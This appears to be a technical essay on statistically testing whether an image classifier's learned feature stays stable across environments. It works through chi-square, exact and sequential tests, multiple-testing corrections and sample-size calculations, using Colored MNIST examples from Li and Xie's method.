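Pezeshki and colleagues propose cross-risk minimisation (XRM), which trains twin networks, each on a random half of the data, and uses each to classify the other half. When a twin confidently predicts a class that differs from the label, XRM often replaces the label with that prediction for the rest of training. With two classes, a wrong prediction made with 90% confidence replaces the label 80% of the time. The twins thus reinforce each other's mistakes and rely increasingly on the shortcut. Finally, XRM puts the examples that both twins classify correctly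 in one environment and the rest in another.

Such splits can help in training. On Pezeshki and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST, a method that minimises the loss of the worst-performing group reached a worst-group accuracy of 69.5% with XRM's environments and 10.2% with the original ones. But these splits are no use for Li and Xie's test, because both methods use the true labels to assign examples to environments.

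Creager and colleagues describe a simple version of EIIL that sorts the examples into bins by the model's score, then puts all the examples with label 1 in one environment and the rest in another. No other split violates invariance more. If a model that uses only shape in Colored MNIST assigns 200 images to class 1, about 150 of them have label 1 and go into the first environment, while the other 50 go into the second. Precision is then 100% in the first environment and 0% in the second, and the p-value is practically zero, so the test rejects shape even though it is the causal feature.

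A p-value is valid only if, under the null hypothesis, the split is independent of the label given the feature. EIIL breaks this condition because it chooses the split to make the two as dependent as possible given the feature. XRM has the same fault, because one of its environments contains only the examples that both twins got right. A model that makes the same predictions as the twins has 100% precision there by construction, whether it relies on colour or on shape.

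A user cannot tell from the training data alone which feature is the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues built two versions of the coloured digits, with shape as the stable feature in one and colour in the other, and the pooled training data have the same distribution in both. The user therefore needs outside knowledge about which feature should stay linked to the label.

Sample splitting removes the bias that comes from searching for the most damaging environments. A user can choose a rule for forming the environments on one half of the data and run the test on the other half, using only images that the model did not train on. But the rule must not use the labels in the second half. If the user trained twins on one half and sorted the other half by the twins' mistakes, precision would still be 100% in one of the environments.

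A rule that uses only the images can also mislead. Suppose the search on the first half suggests splitting Colored MNIST by colour, and the user tests a shape model on the second half at e = 0.1. Among digits from 0 to 4, 96.4% of the green images have label 1 but only 25% of the red ones do, so the test rejects shape, which is the causal feature. The p-value is valid, but for a different hypothesis, that colour adds no information about the label once shape is known. This hypothesis is false because the label influences the colour, so the environments must not be defined by a variable that the label influences.

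It is safer to split the data by recorded information about how they were produced. Creager and colleagues mention hospital, department and device identifiers, but note that it is often unclear how to turn these into environments. The variable used for the split should be fixed before the label arises. The scanner used for a patient's first X-ray may meet this condition, but the ward that admitted the patient after a diagnosis does not.

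Sample splitting works well with variables of this kind. Suppose a user has ten of them, and the label distribution given the feature depends on none of them. If the user runs ten independent tests and reports the smallest p-value, it will fall below 0.05 about 40% of the time. Picking the most suspicious variable on one half of the data and testing only that variable on the other half brings the false alarm rate back to about 5%.

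If the records contain nothing suitable, an inferred split can still help identify a possible spurious feature. When Pezeshki and colleagues applied XRM to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with no recorded environments, the groups it found for planes and deer differed in background colour. A user who sees this can suspect background colour and collect labelled photographs of planes and deer in which the usual background colours are less common.

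## Running the chi-square test on predicted classes

The class-level test needs one small table of counts for each predicted class. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Freeze the model, including its decision threshold, and fix the significance level and the sample sizes.
2. Run the model on images from the validation environment, and on images from the training environment that it did not train on.
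3. Within each predicted class, draw a random sample of images from each environment and find out their true labels.
4. For each predicted class, make a table with one row per environment and one column per true label.
5. Compute a chi-square statistic and a p-value from each table.
6. Adjust the significance level for the number of tables.
7. Reject the learned feature if any p-value is below the adjusted level. Otherwise, keep the ERM model.

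The user can sample within predicted classes because each hypothesis concerns only the images that received one prediction. This also saves labelling. If a model predicts class 1 for 5% of images, a random 200 would contain about ten of them, but the user can run the model first and then label 200 images from that predicted class. The choice of images must not depend on their true labels. If 90% of the validation images in a predicted class have label 1 and the user samples equal numbers of each label, the share falls to 50%, and the test will reject a good feature.

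The images must also be independent. Suppose the 200 validation images are 40 photographs that each appear five times. The statistic is then five times its value for the 40 photographs alone, and a test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis about 38% of the time. Several scans of one patient, or several video frames of one cow, cause a milder form of the same problem. The simplest remedy is to use one image per patient or cow.

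### The one-sample test

The one-sample test treats the label proportions in the training environment as known. For one predicted class, let p_j be the proportion of training-environment images with true label j, n the number of validation images, and O_j the number of those with true label j. The statistic is

X² = Σ_j (O_j − n·p_j)² / (n·p_j).

Each term in X² compares an observed count with the expected count n·p_j. If the null hypothesis is true and the expected counts are large enough, X² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, where K is the number of possible labels. The degrees of freedom are the number of counts that can vary freely once the total is fixed. With two labels and 200 images, the count for label 1 determines the count for label 0, so there is one degree of freedom, and the test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level when X²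 is at least 3.84.

Penn State's *Lesson 16* shows that, with two labels, this statistic is the square of the usual z-statistic for a single proportion, and the p-values are identical. The earlier example, with 176 correct images where the training precision implied 180, was therefore a one-sample chi-square test. Its statistic is 16/180 + 16/20 = 0.89, which gives the p-value of 0.35.

### The two-sample test

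The training proportions are usually estimates from a limited number of images. The two-sample test, which statisticians call a test of homogeneity, allows for the error in both samples. It pools the two samples to estimate the proportions that they would share under the null hypothesis, then compares each sample with the pooled estimate:

X² = Σ_s Σ_j (O_sj − E_sj)² / E_sj, where E_sj = n_s · (O_train,j + O_val,j) / (n_train + n_val).

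Here s is either the training or the validation environment, n_s is the number of images from it, and O_sj is the number of those with label j. To find the degrees of freedom, Habing (2016), in *Chi-Square Test for Homogeneity*, starts with the table's 2K cells and subtracts K − 1 for the pooled proportions, because the last one follows from the others, and 2 for the known row totals. This leaves K − 1, the same as in the one-sample test, so the cut-off is the same and only the statistic differs.

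The three examples below show how much the statistic can differ. Each uses 200 images per environment, all predicted to be class 1. The one-sample test treats the training share as exact.

| Images with label 1, training | Images with label 1, validation | One-sample X² | Two-sample X² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 20 | 1,422 | 256 |
| 180 | 166 | 10.9 | 4.2 |
| 150 | 143 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

In the second row, the one-sample p-value is about 0.001 and the two-sample p-value is about 0.04. The one-sample p-value would be right if the training precision were known to be 90%, but the two-sample p-value is right if 90% is only an estimate from 200 images.

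OpenStax's *11.4 Test for Homogeneity* states that a goodness-of-fit test "will not suffice to decide whether two populations follow the same unknown distribution". How much using one anyway raises the false alarm rate depends on the relative sizes of the samples. If both have 200 images, a one-sample test at a nominal 5% has a false alarm rate of about 17%, because the difference between the two proportions varies more than the formula assumes. A larger training sample reduces the problem. Li and Xie's training environments contain 25,000 images each. A user who held back 5,000 of them would have about 2,500 in each predicted class, and the false alarm rate with 200 validation images would be about 6%. The one-sample test is then a fair approximation, but the two-sample test requires nothing extra and is still the better default.

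The textbook correction for unknown probabilities in the one-sample test does not apply here. It subtracts one degree of freedom for each parameter estimated from the data being tested, but these proportions come from a separate sample. With two labels, it would also leave zero degrees of freedom.

SciPy, the standard Python library for scientific computing, has two defaults that can mislead users. Its one-sample function assumes that all categories are equally likely unless the user supplies expected counts. Without them, the function tests whether precision is 50%, and a model with 180 correct images out of 200 fails with a statistic of 128. The two-sample function applies Yates' continuity correction to a two-by-two table by default. The correction moves each observed count half a unit towards its expected count, which makes the test less likely to reject. In the second row of the table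 above, it lowers the statistic from 4.2 to 3.6 and raises the p-value from 0.04 to 0.06. Using the correction and omitting it are both defensible, but the user should decide before seeing the result.

### The published result: trained at e = 0.1, tested at e = 0.9

The first row of that table is an idealised version of Li and Xie's main experiment, in which the model classifies only by colour. For predicted class 1, the expected counts are 180 with label 1 and 20 with label 0, and at e = 0.9 the observed counts would be roughly reversed. The one-sample statistic is 160²/180 + 160²/20, or about 1,422. In the two-sample test, the pooled sample has 200 images with each label, so all four expected counts are 100 and the statistic is 4 × 80²/100 = 256. Predicted class 0 gives the same figures with the labels exchanged. Both statistics are far above the cut-off of 3.84, so both versions of the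 test clearly reject the null hypothesis.

Li and Xie ran the experiment ten times and plotted the p-values for both predicted classes. They report p-values close to 0 for the ERM feature at e = 0.9, and above 0.05 for the FMI feature in both environments.

The paper does not make clear whether the test was one-sample or two-sample. It describes a goodness-of-fit test that requires only a sample from the new environment, which suggests the one-sample version, but its appendix describes drawing 200 images from each of the two distributions, which suggests the two-sample version. The choice makes no practical difference at e = 0.9, but it could have mattered for training at e = 0.8 and validation at e = 0.7, where the test did not reject. With 200 images, the one-sample test would reject a pure colour classifier about 92% of the time if the training precision were known, while the two-sample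 test would reject it only about 64% of the time.

The result for ERM is more convincing than the result for FMI. When the null hypothesis is true, p-values are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so ten of them should average about 0.5. If the plotted points are averages over the ten runs, a point just above the 0.05 line would be a bad sign for FMI, because the p-values from ten independent tests of a true null hypothesis have about a one in 3.6 million chance of averaging 0.1 or less. The number of runs in which the test rejected the null hypothesis would be easier to interpret.

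Li and Xie also plot p-values in the training environment. This is a useful control because any frozen model's predicted classes have the same distribution in two fresh samples from one environment. If the test rejects much more than 5% of the time in this control, something is wrong with the procedure, such as duplicate images or a badly chosen reference sample.

### The reference sample must be held out

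The training proportions have to come from images the model did not train on. Suppose an overfitted model has 99% precision for class 1 on its training examples but 90% on fresh images from the same environment. If the user takes 99% as the reference and tests 200 fresh images, the expected counts are 198 and 2, and the observed counts are about 180 and 20. The statistic is 18²/198 + 18²/2, or about 164, so the test rejects decisively even though the environment has not changed.

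The two-sample test has the same problem. If the model classifies 198 of 200 training images and 180 of 200 fresh ones correctly, the statistic is 15.6, still far above 3.84. More data increase the statistic, because the gap in accuracy comes from memorisation and does not shrink as the samples grow.

Memorisation can make the test reject a causal feature that the model has learned. On Colored MNIST, a large network could learn shape and also memorise the quarter of training labels that disagree with it. Its precision would then be near 100% on its training examples and 75% on new images, so the test would reject shape if it used those training examples as the reference sample.

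The test can also miss a real difference. If the model's true precision is 80% in the training environment and 90% in the validation environment, but its precision on its own training examples is also 90%, the test finds no difference.

A model's precision is also slightly too high on images that were used to choose it. If someone trains 50 versions and keeps the one with the highest held-out accuracy, part of its lead on those images is luck. It is cleaner to split the training environment's data into three parts: one for fitting the model, one for choosing between versions and one for calculating the reference proportions.

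### Small and empty cells

The chi-square distribution is an approximation, and it becomes unreliable when expected counts are small. The usual rule is that every expected count should be at least 5. SciPy's documentation applies the same minimum to the observed counts. The rule is harder to meet for accurate models, because they make few errors. In the one-sample test, a class with 90% precision needs 50 images to have 5 expected errors, and a class with 99% precision needs 500.

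With two labels, an exact binomial test can replace the one-sample chi-square test. It adds up the probabilities of all outcomes that are no more likely than the observed one, so it needs no approximation. For example, suppose a class has a known precision of 98%, and four of its 60 validation images are wrong when only 1.2 errors were expected. The chi-square p-value is about 0.01, but the exact p-value is about 0.03. At the threshold of 0.025 required by the correction for two predicted classes, a user would reject with the chi-square test but not with the exact test.

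Fisher's exact test is the usual choice for a two-by-two table that compares two samples. Minitab's *Are the results of my chi-square test invalid?* describes it as accurate for all sample sizes. The test fixes the row and column totals and calculates how likely each possible table would be if the labels were unrelated to the environment. For more than two labels, a permutation test works in a similar way. The user pools the images in one predicted class, shuffles them between the two environments several thousand times, and counts how often the shuffled statistic is at least as large as the original one.

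Minitab also suggests combining categories with low expected counts. If a model's "cow" predictions include a few camels, horses and sheep, the user could merge these into "not cow". The test then compares only the precision of the class and cannot detect a change from mistaking horses for cows to mistaking camels for cows. The user should choose which categories to merge before seeing the validation labels, because choosing afterwards could hide a difference.

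An empty cell needs more care. If none of the 200 "cow" predictions in the training sample was a camel, the expected count is zero and the one-sample formula divides by zero. An exact one-sample test would give camels a probability of zero and reject as soon as one appeared, even though 200 images without a camel are quite compatible with a true rate of 1%. Fisher's test avoids both problems. If three of the 200 validation images are camels and all the other images in both samples are cows, its p-value is about 0.25.

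If a label is missing from both samples, the user can drop its column and reduce the degrees of freedom by one. If the model never predicts a class in one environment, the user cannot test the hypothesis for that class. The user should record the class as untested, because software that skips it can make the result look like a pass.

### Combining the results for several classes

Li and Xie's procedure produces one p-value for each predicted class, and each of their plots has a line at 0.05. They do not explain how to combine the K results into one decision. If the user rejects the feature whenever any p-value is below 0.05, the false alarm rate grows with the number of classes. For independent tests of true null hypotheses, the chance of at least one rejection is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% with two tests and about 40% with ten.

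The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With two predicted classes, a p-value must be below 0.025 to reject, and with ten it must be below 0.005. This keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Testing each class separately also shows which class failed, which can help the user guess what the model relies on.

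Another option is to add the K statistics and compare the total to a chi-square distribution with K(K − 1) degrees of freedom. This assumes the tests are independent, which is reasonable here because the predicted classes contain different images. With two classes, the total has two degrees of freedom and a cut-off of 5.99. With ten classes, it has 90 and a cut-off of about 113, provided the expected counts in all the cells are large enough.

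The Bonferroni correction is better at finding a large change in one class, and the sum is better at finding small changes in many. With two classes, the Bonferroni cut-off for each statistic is 5.02, and the cut-off for the sum is 5.99. Statistics of 5.5 and 0.2 lead to a rejection under Bonferroni, but their sum of 5.7 is too small for one. Two statistics of 3.5 are each too small for a rejection under Bonferroni, but their sum of 7.0 leads to one. A spurious feature such as colour usually affects every class, which favours the sum. But a user who calculates both and reports the more convenient one is again using an uncorrected test.

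### Testing repeatedly during training

Li and Xie plot the p-values as training proceeds. Such a plot is a good way to see when a network starts to rely on a shortcut, but it contains many tests and can be misused in two ways.

Rejecting a model because its p-value fell below 0.05 at any one checkpoint raises the false alarm rate. With 20 checkpoints, each tested on a fresh sample, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64% even if the feature is invariant throughout. Reusing the same images makes the results more alike, which lowers this chance, but it is still above 5%.

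Searching for a checkpoint that passes is more dangerous, because it produces false passes. If every checkpoint relies on the background and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, at least one of ten independent tests will fail to reject about 89% of the time. Someone who keeps that checkpoint has used the validation environment to choose the model, so they need a third environment for a valid test.

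The procedure must include the choice of checkpoint, because different versions of a model may use different features, and a pass for one version is little evidence about another. When Li and Xie trained FMI at e = 0.1, it scored 30.7% at e = 0.9 if they selected the model on data from the training environment, and 71.1% if they selected it on data from e = 0.9. A model that used only shape would score about 75%, so the first version was clearly not using only shape.

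The simplest safeguard is to choose the checkpoint by a rule that uses only training-environment data, such as the lowest held-out loss, and then run the test once. If the user has good reason to test several checkpoints, the Bonferroni correction should cover all of them. Five checkpoints and two predicted classes make ten tests, so the threshold is 0.005.

Even with a fixed model, false alarms become more likely if the user tests repeatedly as labels arrive, for example when a doctor reviews 40 scans a week. Testing at the 0.05 level after each of five equal batches gives a false alarm rate of about 14%. A threshold of about 0.016 for every test brings the rate back to 5%, as long as the user fixes the number of tests in advance.

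A sequential test lets the user check after every label and stop at any time. Suppose the training precision for class 1 is known to be 90%. The user picks an alternative precision in advance, say 50%, and starts with the number 1. Each validation image with label 1 multiplies this number by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each image with label 0 multiplies it by 0.5/0.1 = 5. The test rejects if the number ever reaches 20. Under the null hypothesis, the expected value stays at 1 however many labels arrive, so Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20 to 1 in 20, or 5%. With two predicted classes, the user runs one test for each and raises both thresholds to 40.

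For a colour classifier at e = 0.9, nine in ten class 1 predictions have label 0, so with a limit of 20 the test rejects after two images 81% of the time. The test performs worse when the alternative is badly chosen. If the true precision in the validation environment is 85%, the number tends to shrink, and the test may never reject. An alternative closer to 90% would suit such small changes better. The reference precision must also come from a large held-out sample, because this simple version, like the one-sample chi-square test, does not account for error in it.

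## How many labelled examples the test needs

Li and Xie drew 200 images from each environment, far more than they needed to detect a colour classifier at e = 0.9, where precision falls from 90% to 10%. The Cambridge research unit MRC CBU lists 7 cases per group for a change that large in its table *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*. For smaller changes, 200 can be too few. A user can calculate the number needed before paying for any labels, given the significance level, the desired power, the precision in training and the smallest change in precision worth finding.

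### From a difference in precision to power

For one predicted class in a problem with two labels, let p_T be the precision in the training environment, p_V the true precision in the validation environment, d the difference between them, and n the number of validation images from that class.

The one-sample test treats p_T as known. Under the null hypothesis, the observed precision varies around p_T with a standard error of s₀ = √(p_T(1 − p_T)/n), and at the 0.05 level the test rejects if the observed precision is more than 1.96·s₀ from p_T. But if the true precision is p_V, the observed precision varies around p_V, with a standard error of s₁ = √(p_V(1 − p_V)/n). The rejection boundary is then b standard errors from p_V, where

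b = (d − 1.96·s₀) / s₁.

The power is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable is below b. This is 50% for b = 0, 80% for b = 0.84 and 90% for b = 1.28.

Suppose precision falls from 90% to 80% and the user labels 200 validation images. Then s₀ is 0.021, so the test rejects when the observed precision is below about 85.8%. Since s₁ is 0.028, this boundary is about 2.07 standard errors above the true precision of 80%, and the power is 98%.

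For the two-sample test with n images from each environment, the formula for b is the same but both standard errors are larger, because both precisions are now estimates. With m as the midpoint of p_T and p_V,

s₀ = √(2m(1 − m)/n) and s₁ = √((p_T(1 − p_T) + p_V(1 − p_V))/n).

In the same example, s₀ rises to 0.036 and s₁ to 0.035, b falls to 0.85, and the power is only 80%.

These formulas are approximate. For a fall from 90% to 85% with 200 images, the one-sample formula gives a power of 63%, while an exact binomial calculation gives about 60%. The formulas apply only to counts in predicted classes, so tests on continuous features need their own calculations.

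### Sample sizes for 80% power

Setting b to 0.84 and solving for n gives the sample size for 80% power. For the one-sample test, this is the formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of an engineering statistics handbook:

n = [1.96·√(p_T(1 − p_T)) + 0.84·√(p_V(1 − p_V))]² / d².

For the two-sample test, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, a guide for heart and lung surgeons, give the matching formula:

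n = [1.96·√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84·√(p_T(1 − p_T) + p_V(1 − p_V))]² / d².

The table applies both formulas at a significance level of 0.05.

| Precision in training | Precision in validation | One-sample test: validation images | Two-sample test: images per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 86 | 199 |
| 90% | 85% | 316 | 686 |
| 90% | 88% | 1,856 | 3,841 |
| 80% | 70% | 137 | 294 |

MRC CBU gives nearly the same two-sample figures for the first and last rows, 201 and 295.

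The number of images needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples it. The increase from the first row to the second is a little less than fourfold because a precision of 85% varies less from sample to sample than one of 80%. For the same reason, a 10-point fall from 80% takes more images to detect than a 10-point fall from 90%.

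A stricter significance level or a higher power also requires more labelled examples. Raising the power from 80% to 90% increases the two-sample figure in the first row from 199 to 266. A test with a continuity correction needs about 219 images per environment for 80% power, according to the adjusted formula in the *power twoproportions* manual page for the statistics package Stata.

The two samples can differ in size. Labelled images from the training environment are often plentiful, and using more of them reduces the number of validation images that need labels. With 2,500 held-out training images in a predicted class, the two-sample test needs about 90 validation images to detect a fall in precision from 90% to 80% with 80% power. The one-sample test needs 86, but it assumes that the training precision is known exactly.

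If labels are scarce, the user can instead calculate the smallest difference that the test would probably detect with the available sample. With 50 images per environment and a training precision of 90%, the two-sample test has 80% power only for a fall of about 23 points. A user who needs to detect a 10-point fall should know before running the test that this sample is probably too small.

The user still has to choose the difference to plan for. Hickey and colleagues say that in a clinical study this choice depends on clinical judgement, so a statistician cannot make it alone. For Li and Xie's check, a useful guide is the model described earlier that is trained on the suspected feature alone. The change in its precision between the two environments is roughly the gap that complete reliance on that feature would produce. The model being tested may rely on the feature only partly, so the user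 should plan for a smaller gap.

### The count applies to each predicted class

These figures are for one predicted class, so the rarest class usually determines how much data the test needs. Suppose a model flags 2% of scans as showing a tumour. To get 199 flagged scans from each environment, a hospital has to run the model on about 10,000 scans from each, although it only has to label the flagged ones. If it has only a random sample of 1,000 labelled scans, the model will flag only about 20 of them. Even if the training precision is known to be 90%, a test on 20 scans would reliably detect only a fall of more than about 20 percentage points.

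The Bonferroni correction increases the number of examples needed. With two predicted classes, it replaces 1.96 in the formulas with 2.24, and the two-sample test then needs 242 examples per predicted class from each environment, instead of 199, to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. With ten predicted classes, it needs 338 per class, or 3,380 images from each environment.

These figures give 80% power in each class separately, which is more than the user needs if the shortcut affects all the classes. Suppose precision falls from 90% to 80% in both classes of a two-class problem, and the user tests each class at the 0.025 level with 199 images per environment. Each test has only 71% power, but the chance that at least one rejects is 92%. A user who suspects a shortcut in only one class, such as a hospital's mark on scans of patients with tumours, should choose the sample size for that class alone.

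Some images may never get a usable label. If annotators cannot agree on 10% of the images, the user should draw 222 to end up with about 199 labelled ones. This works only if the unlabelled images resemble the rest. If they are mostly the model's mistakes, the measured precision will be too high.

### A published case: trained at e = 0.8, tested at e = 0.7

These formulas help interpret Li and Xie's result from training at e = 0.8 and validating at e = 0.7. The test "usually would not reject" the ERM feature, which they judged good enough.

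At e = 0.8, the odds that a red image has label 1 are 4 to 1, while shape gives odds of only 3 to 1. The best classifier therefore follows colour, with a precision of 80% in training and 70% in validation. If the test passes this classifier, it accepts one whose accuracy would be 10% at e = 0.1, where only 10% of red images have label 1.

With 200 images per environment, the two-sample test would reject this classifier 64% of the time and the one-sample test 92% of the time. So if the network followed colour, the test should have rejected it more often than not, whichever version Li and Xie used.

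One explanation is that the network did not follow colour consistently. Training favoured colour only weakly, because a classifier that uses only colour is right 80% of the time on the training data and one that uses only shape is right 75% of the time. After a limited number of training steps, a network might use colour for some images and shape for others. The table below shows how this would affect the test, assuming that the choice between colour and shape does not depend on the label.

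| When colour and shape disagree, the network follows | Precision at e = 0.8 | Precision at e = 0.7 | Two-sample test rejects | One-sample test rejects | Accuracy at e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour every time | 80% | 70% | 64% | 92% | 10% |
| Each half of the time | 77.5% | 72.5% | 21% | 40% | 42.5% |
| Shape every time | 75% | 75% | 5% | 5% | 75% |

A network in the middle row would usually pass either version of the test, yet at e = 0.1 it would do worse than a coin toss. The two-sample test would need about 1,177 images per environment to detect such a network with 80% power.

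Chance is a weaker explanation. Li and Xie repeated the experiment ten times. Suppose the repeats were independent and "usually" means that the test did not reject in at least six of them. If the network always followed colour, the probability of at least six non-rejections is about 11% with the two-sample test and less than 1 in 10,000 with the one-sample test. If the network followed colour in half of the disagreements, the probability is about 96% with the two-sample test.

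That reasoning depends on how many runs passed, which Li and Xie do not report. If the points in their plots are averages over the ten runs, a point above the 0.05 line does not mean that most runs passed. When true precision falls from 80% to 70%, 64% of the two-sample p-values are below 0.05, but a few large ones raise the average to about 0.10. So the curve for a pure colour classifier could stay above the line even if the test rejected the classifier in most runs. With the one-sample test, the average would be about 0.02, below the line.

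When the alternative is true, the probability that a p-value falls at or below a given level is the power at that level, as *A note on data splitting with e-values* (2020) explains. The share of runs with a p-value below 0.05 therefore estimates the power at the 0.05 level. The average p-value can also be informative. *P-Values as Random Variables; Expected P-Values* (Samuel-Cahn, 1997) suggests using the expected p-value in place of power because it does not depend on a significance level. For the two-sample test here, the expected p-value is about 0.10 for a network that always follows colour, 0.33 for one that follows colour in half of the disagreements, and 0.50 for one that always follows shape. The average has to be compared with these values rather than with 0.05, which is below all three.

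The published results therefore don't establish which feature the network used. It may have mixed the two features or followed shape. If the test was two-sample and the plotted points are averages, it may also have followed colour throughout. Li and Xie's other experiments show that ERM can follow colour almost completely when the training data favour colour more strongly. A model trained at e = 0.05 scored 5.0% at e = 0.95, exactly what a pure colour classifier would score.

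Two easy additions would have answered the question. Li and Xie say that they tested a sample for efficiency, but every image in Colored MNIST already has a label, so they could have used thousands per predicted class with almost no extra effort. They could also have measured the network's accuracy at e = 0.1, where the three kinds of network in the table differ by more than 30 points.

### Very large samples and differences too small to matter

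With enough images, the test rejects for almost any difference in precision. Two real environments rarely have exactly the same precision, for example because one has slightly more blurred pictures. Suppose each environment has 50,000 images in one predicted class, and the observed precision is 90% in training and 89% in validation. The two-sample statistic is about 26.6 and the p-value is less than one in a million. This is strong evidence that the precisions differ, but most users would not retrain a model over one percentage point.

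Hickey and colleagues give the same warning about large patient registries, where power is rarely a concern and researchers have to ask whether the effect is big enough to matter clinically. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (Machete, 2026) cites the American Statistical Association's principle that nobody should base a scientific or policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

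A user should therefore report the estimated difference with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true difference in about 95% of samples. For two large samples of n images, the interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96·s₁, where s₁ is calculated from the observed precisions instead of p_T and p_V. In the example with 50,000 images, the interval runs from a fall of 0.6 to 1.4 points, so the user can rule out a large change in precision between these two environments.

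The interval is just as useful when the test does not reject. Suppose in one run of the experiment at e = 0.8 and e = 0.7, the network is right on 160 of 200 training images and 144 of 200 validation images. The two-sample p-value is 0.06, so the feature passes. But the confidence interval runs from a rise of 0.3 points to a fall of 16.3 points, which includes the 10-point fall expected of a classifier that uses only colour. An equivalence test formalises this reasoning by checking whether the data rule out every difference larger than a chosen margin.

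A user can also choose the sample size to make the interval narrow enough. If both precisions are near 90%, estimating the difference to within 5 points takes about 277 images per environment.

Some statisticians would deal with doubtful rejections by lowering the significance level instead. Machete reviews a proposal to replace 0.05 with 0.005 for new discoveries, and points out that this makes a test more likely to miss a real effect. In the experiment at e = 0.8 and e = 0.7, it would reduce the two-sample test's chance of detecting a colour classifier from 64% to 31%. A stricter level also does little to stop the test rejecting over trivial differences, because with a large enough sample they become significant at any level. Machete also objects to abolishing thresholds, because that leaves decisions to confidence intervals and ad hoc methods. Li and Xie's workflow has to end with either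 keeping or retraining the model, so it makes sense to keep the test and report the confidence interval beside it.

A small difference can matter. Stata uses data from a trial of aspirin with about 11,000 people in each group. Heart attacks occurred in 1.71% of those not taking aspirin and 0.94% of those taking it. The difference is only 0.77 percentage points (confidence interval 0.47 to 1.07), but it is a reduction of nearly half. Similarly, a fall in precision from 99.5% to 98.7% is less than a percentage point, but it more than doubles the number of errors.

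A model that relies entirely on a shortcut can also show a small gap if the shortcut's link to the label barely changed. Before dismissing a small but significant gap, users can check for this by comparing it with the gap for a model trained on the suspected feature alone. If that model loses 20 points and the real model loses one, the real model probably makes little use of the feature. If both lose one point, the real model may depend on the feature completely.

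## Testing a continuous feature directly

The class-level test misses changes like the one between e = 0.6 and e = 0.4, so a user who relies on the model's probabilities or plans to reuse its featurizer has to test the score or the feature vector. In a real network both are continuous, so there is no table of counts to test.

Lee, Cha and Kim (2026) study the general problem in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*. They add a variable to each observation that records which sample it came from. If the samples are the two environments, this variable is E, and the label has the same distribution given the feature in both environments exactly when Y ⊥ E | φ(X), the condition behind IRM. A conditional two-sample test is therefore closely related to a test of conditional independence, for which statisticians have many methods.

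An ordinary two-sample test on the pairs (feature, label) would reject a sound shape model if the second environment had more digits from 0 to 4, because the pairs would have a different distribution there. A conditional test is difficult because it has to ignore such changes.

### Why no test works for every distribution

Suppose the feature is continuous and a test rejects with probability at most α for every pair of distributions that satisfies the null hypothesis. Lee and colleagues prove that the test then also rejects with probability at most α for every pair that violates it, whatever the sample sizes. At a level of 5%, such a test detects violations no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time. In ordinary two-sample testing, by contrast, permutation tests control false alarms and still have power against some alternatives.

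The theorem holds because a true null hypothesis can produce data that look like those from any false one. Suppose that among images with scores near 0.9, 90% have label 1 in training but only 10% do in validation, so the score is unstable. Now suppose instead that the label depends on the ninth decimal place of the score. In both environments, label 1 has a probability of 90% if that digit is even and 10% if it is odd, but almost all training images happen to have an even digit and almost all validation images an odd one. The null hypothesis is then true, because the exact score determines the probability of label 1 regardless of the environment. A plot of the data would still show the same fall from 90% to 10%.

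A test could inspect the ninth digit, but the dependence could equally be in the twelfth digit or some other fine pattern. The imitations, averaged over enough such patterns, produce almost the same data distribution as the unstable score. A test that rejects at most 5% of the time in every imitation can therefore reject only about 5% of the time when the score is unstable. Lee and colleagues' theorem assumes that the label is continuous too, so it does not cover a binary label, but this argument works for one. Their proof builds on a 2020 theorem by Shah and Peters about conditional independence.

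The theorem does not apply to predicted classes because they lack the fine detail that could hide such a pattern. Hundreds of images share each class, and Fisher's exact test limits false alarms for any label distribution while still having power. However, the user must test the coarser hypothesis instead of the original one.

Any useful test of a continuous feature has to make an assumption that rules out the imitations. The natural one is smoothness, which means that images with nearly the same feature value have nearly the same label probabilities. How strong this assumption has to be depends on the test. Suppose a user sorts scores into bands and treats all scores between 0.8 and 1 as equal. If the model is perfectly calibrated in both environments, but the scores in this band are near 0.95 in training and near 0.85 in validation, the share of label 1 in the band falls from 95% to 85%.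 With 200 images in the band from each environment, a two-sample chi-square test would reject this sound model about 92% of the time. Narrower bands reduce the error but leave fewer images in each.

### Converting a conditional independence test

Most conditional independence tests assume that every observation, including its environment, is an independent draw from one joint distribution. The number of images from each environment would then vary by chance. In a two-sample design the user fixes both numbers in advance, and this can upset a test's calibration. Lee and colleagues restore the missing randomness by discarding a few observations:

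1. Choose a total slightly smaller than the number of images available.
2. Draw at random how many of these should come from the training environment, using a binomial distribution with that environment's share of the data. The rest come from the validation environment.
3. If either number exceeds the images available, stop and do not reject.
4. Otherwise, take those numbers of images, record the environment of each, shuffle them together and run the conditional independence test.

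With 200 images from each environment, the main version of the procedure keeps 341 of the 400 images. A tighter version keeps 383, but at the setting in the paper's table, about 36% of runs need more images than one of the environments has, and every such run counts as a pass. Limiting the risk of a shortfall to about 1% for each environment would reduce the number kept to roughly 357.

The converted test is valid and powerful in large samples if the original test is, provided that neither environment's share of the data shrinks towards zero. The converted test also inherits the original's assumptions. In one simulation, the subsampling reduced the false rejection rate of RCIT, a fast kernel test, from 50% to 4.8%. But it raised the rate for a variable importance test based on random forests from 4–7% to 25–28%, so the conversion can make a test less reliable.

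The generalised covariance measure, which Shah and Peters proposed alongside their theorem, is one of the simplest tests to convert. It fits two regressions on the feature, one to predict the label and one to predict the environment. For each image, it multiplies the two prediction errors:

(Y − predicted label) × (E − predicted environment).

If the null hypothesis is true, the two errors are uncorrelated at every feature value, so the average of their product should be near zero. The test rejects if it is too far from zero. Both regressions have to be accurate, which is why the test relies on smoothness. Lee and colleagues show that when the regressions are known exactly, the test works with fixed sample sizes and without the subsampling.

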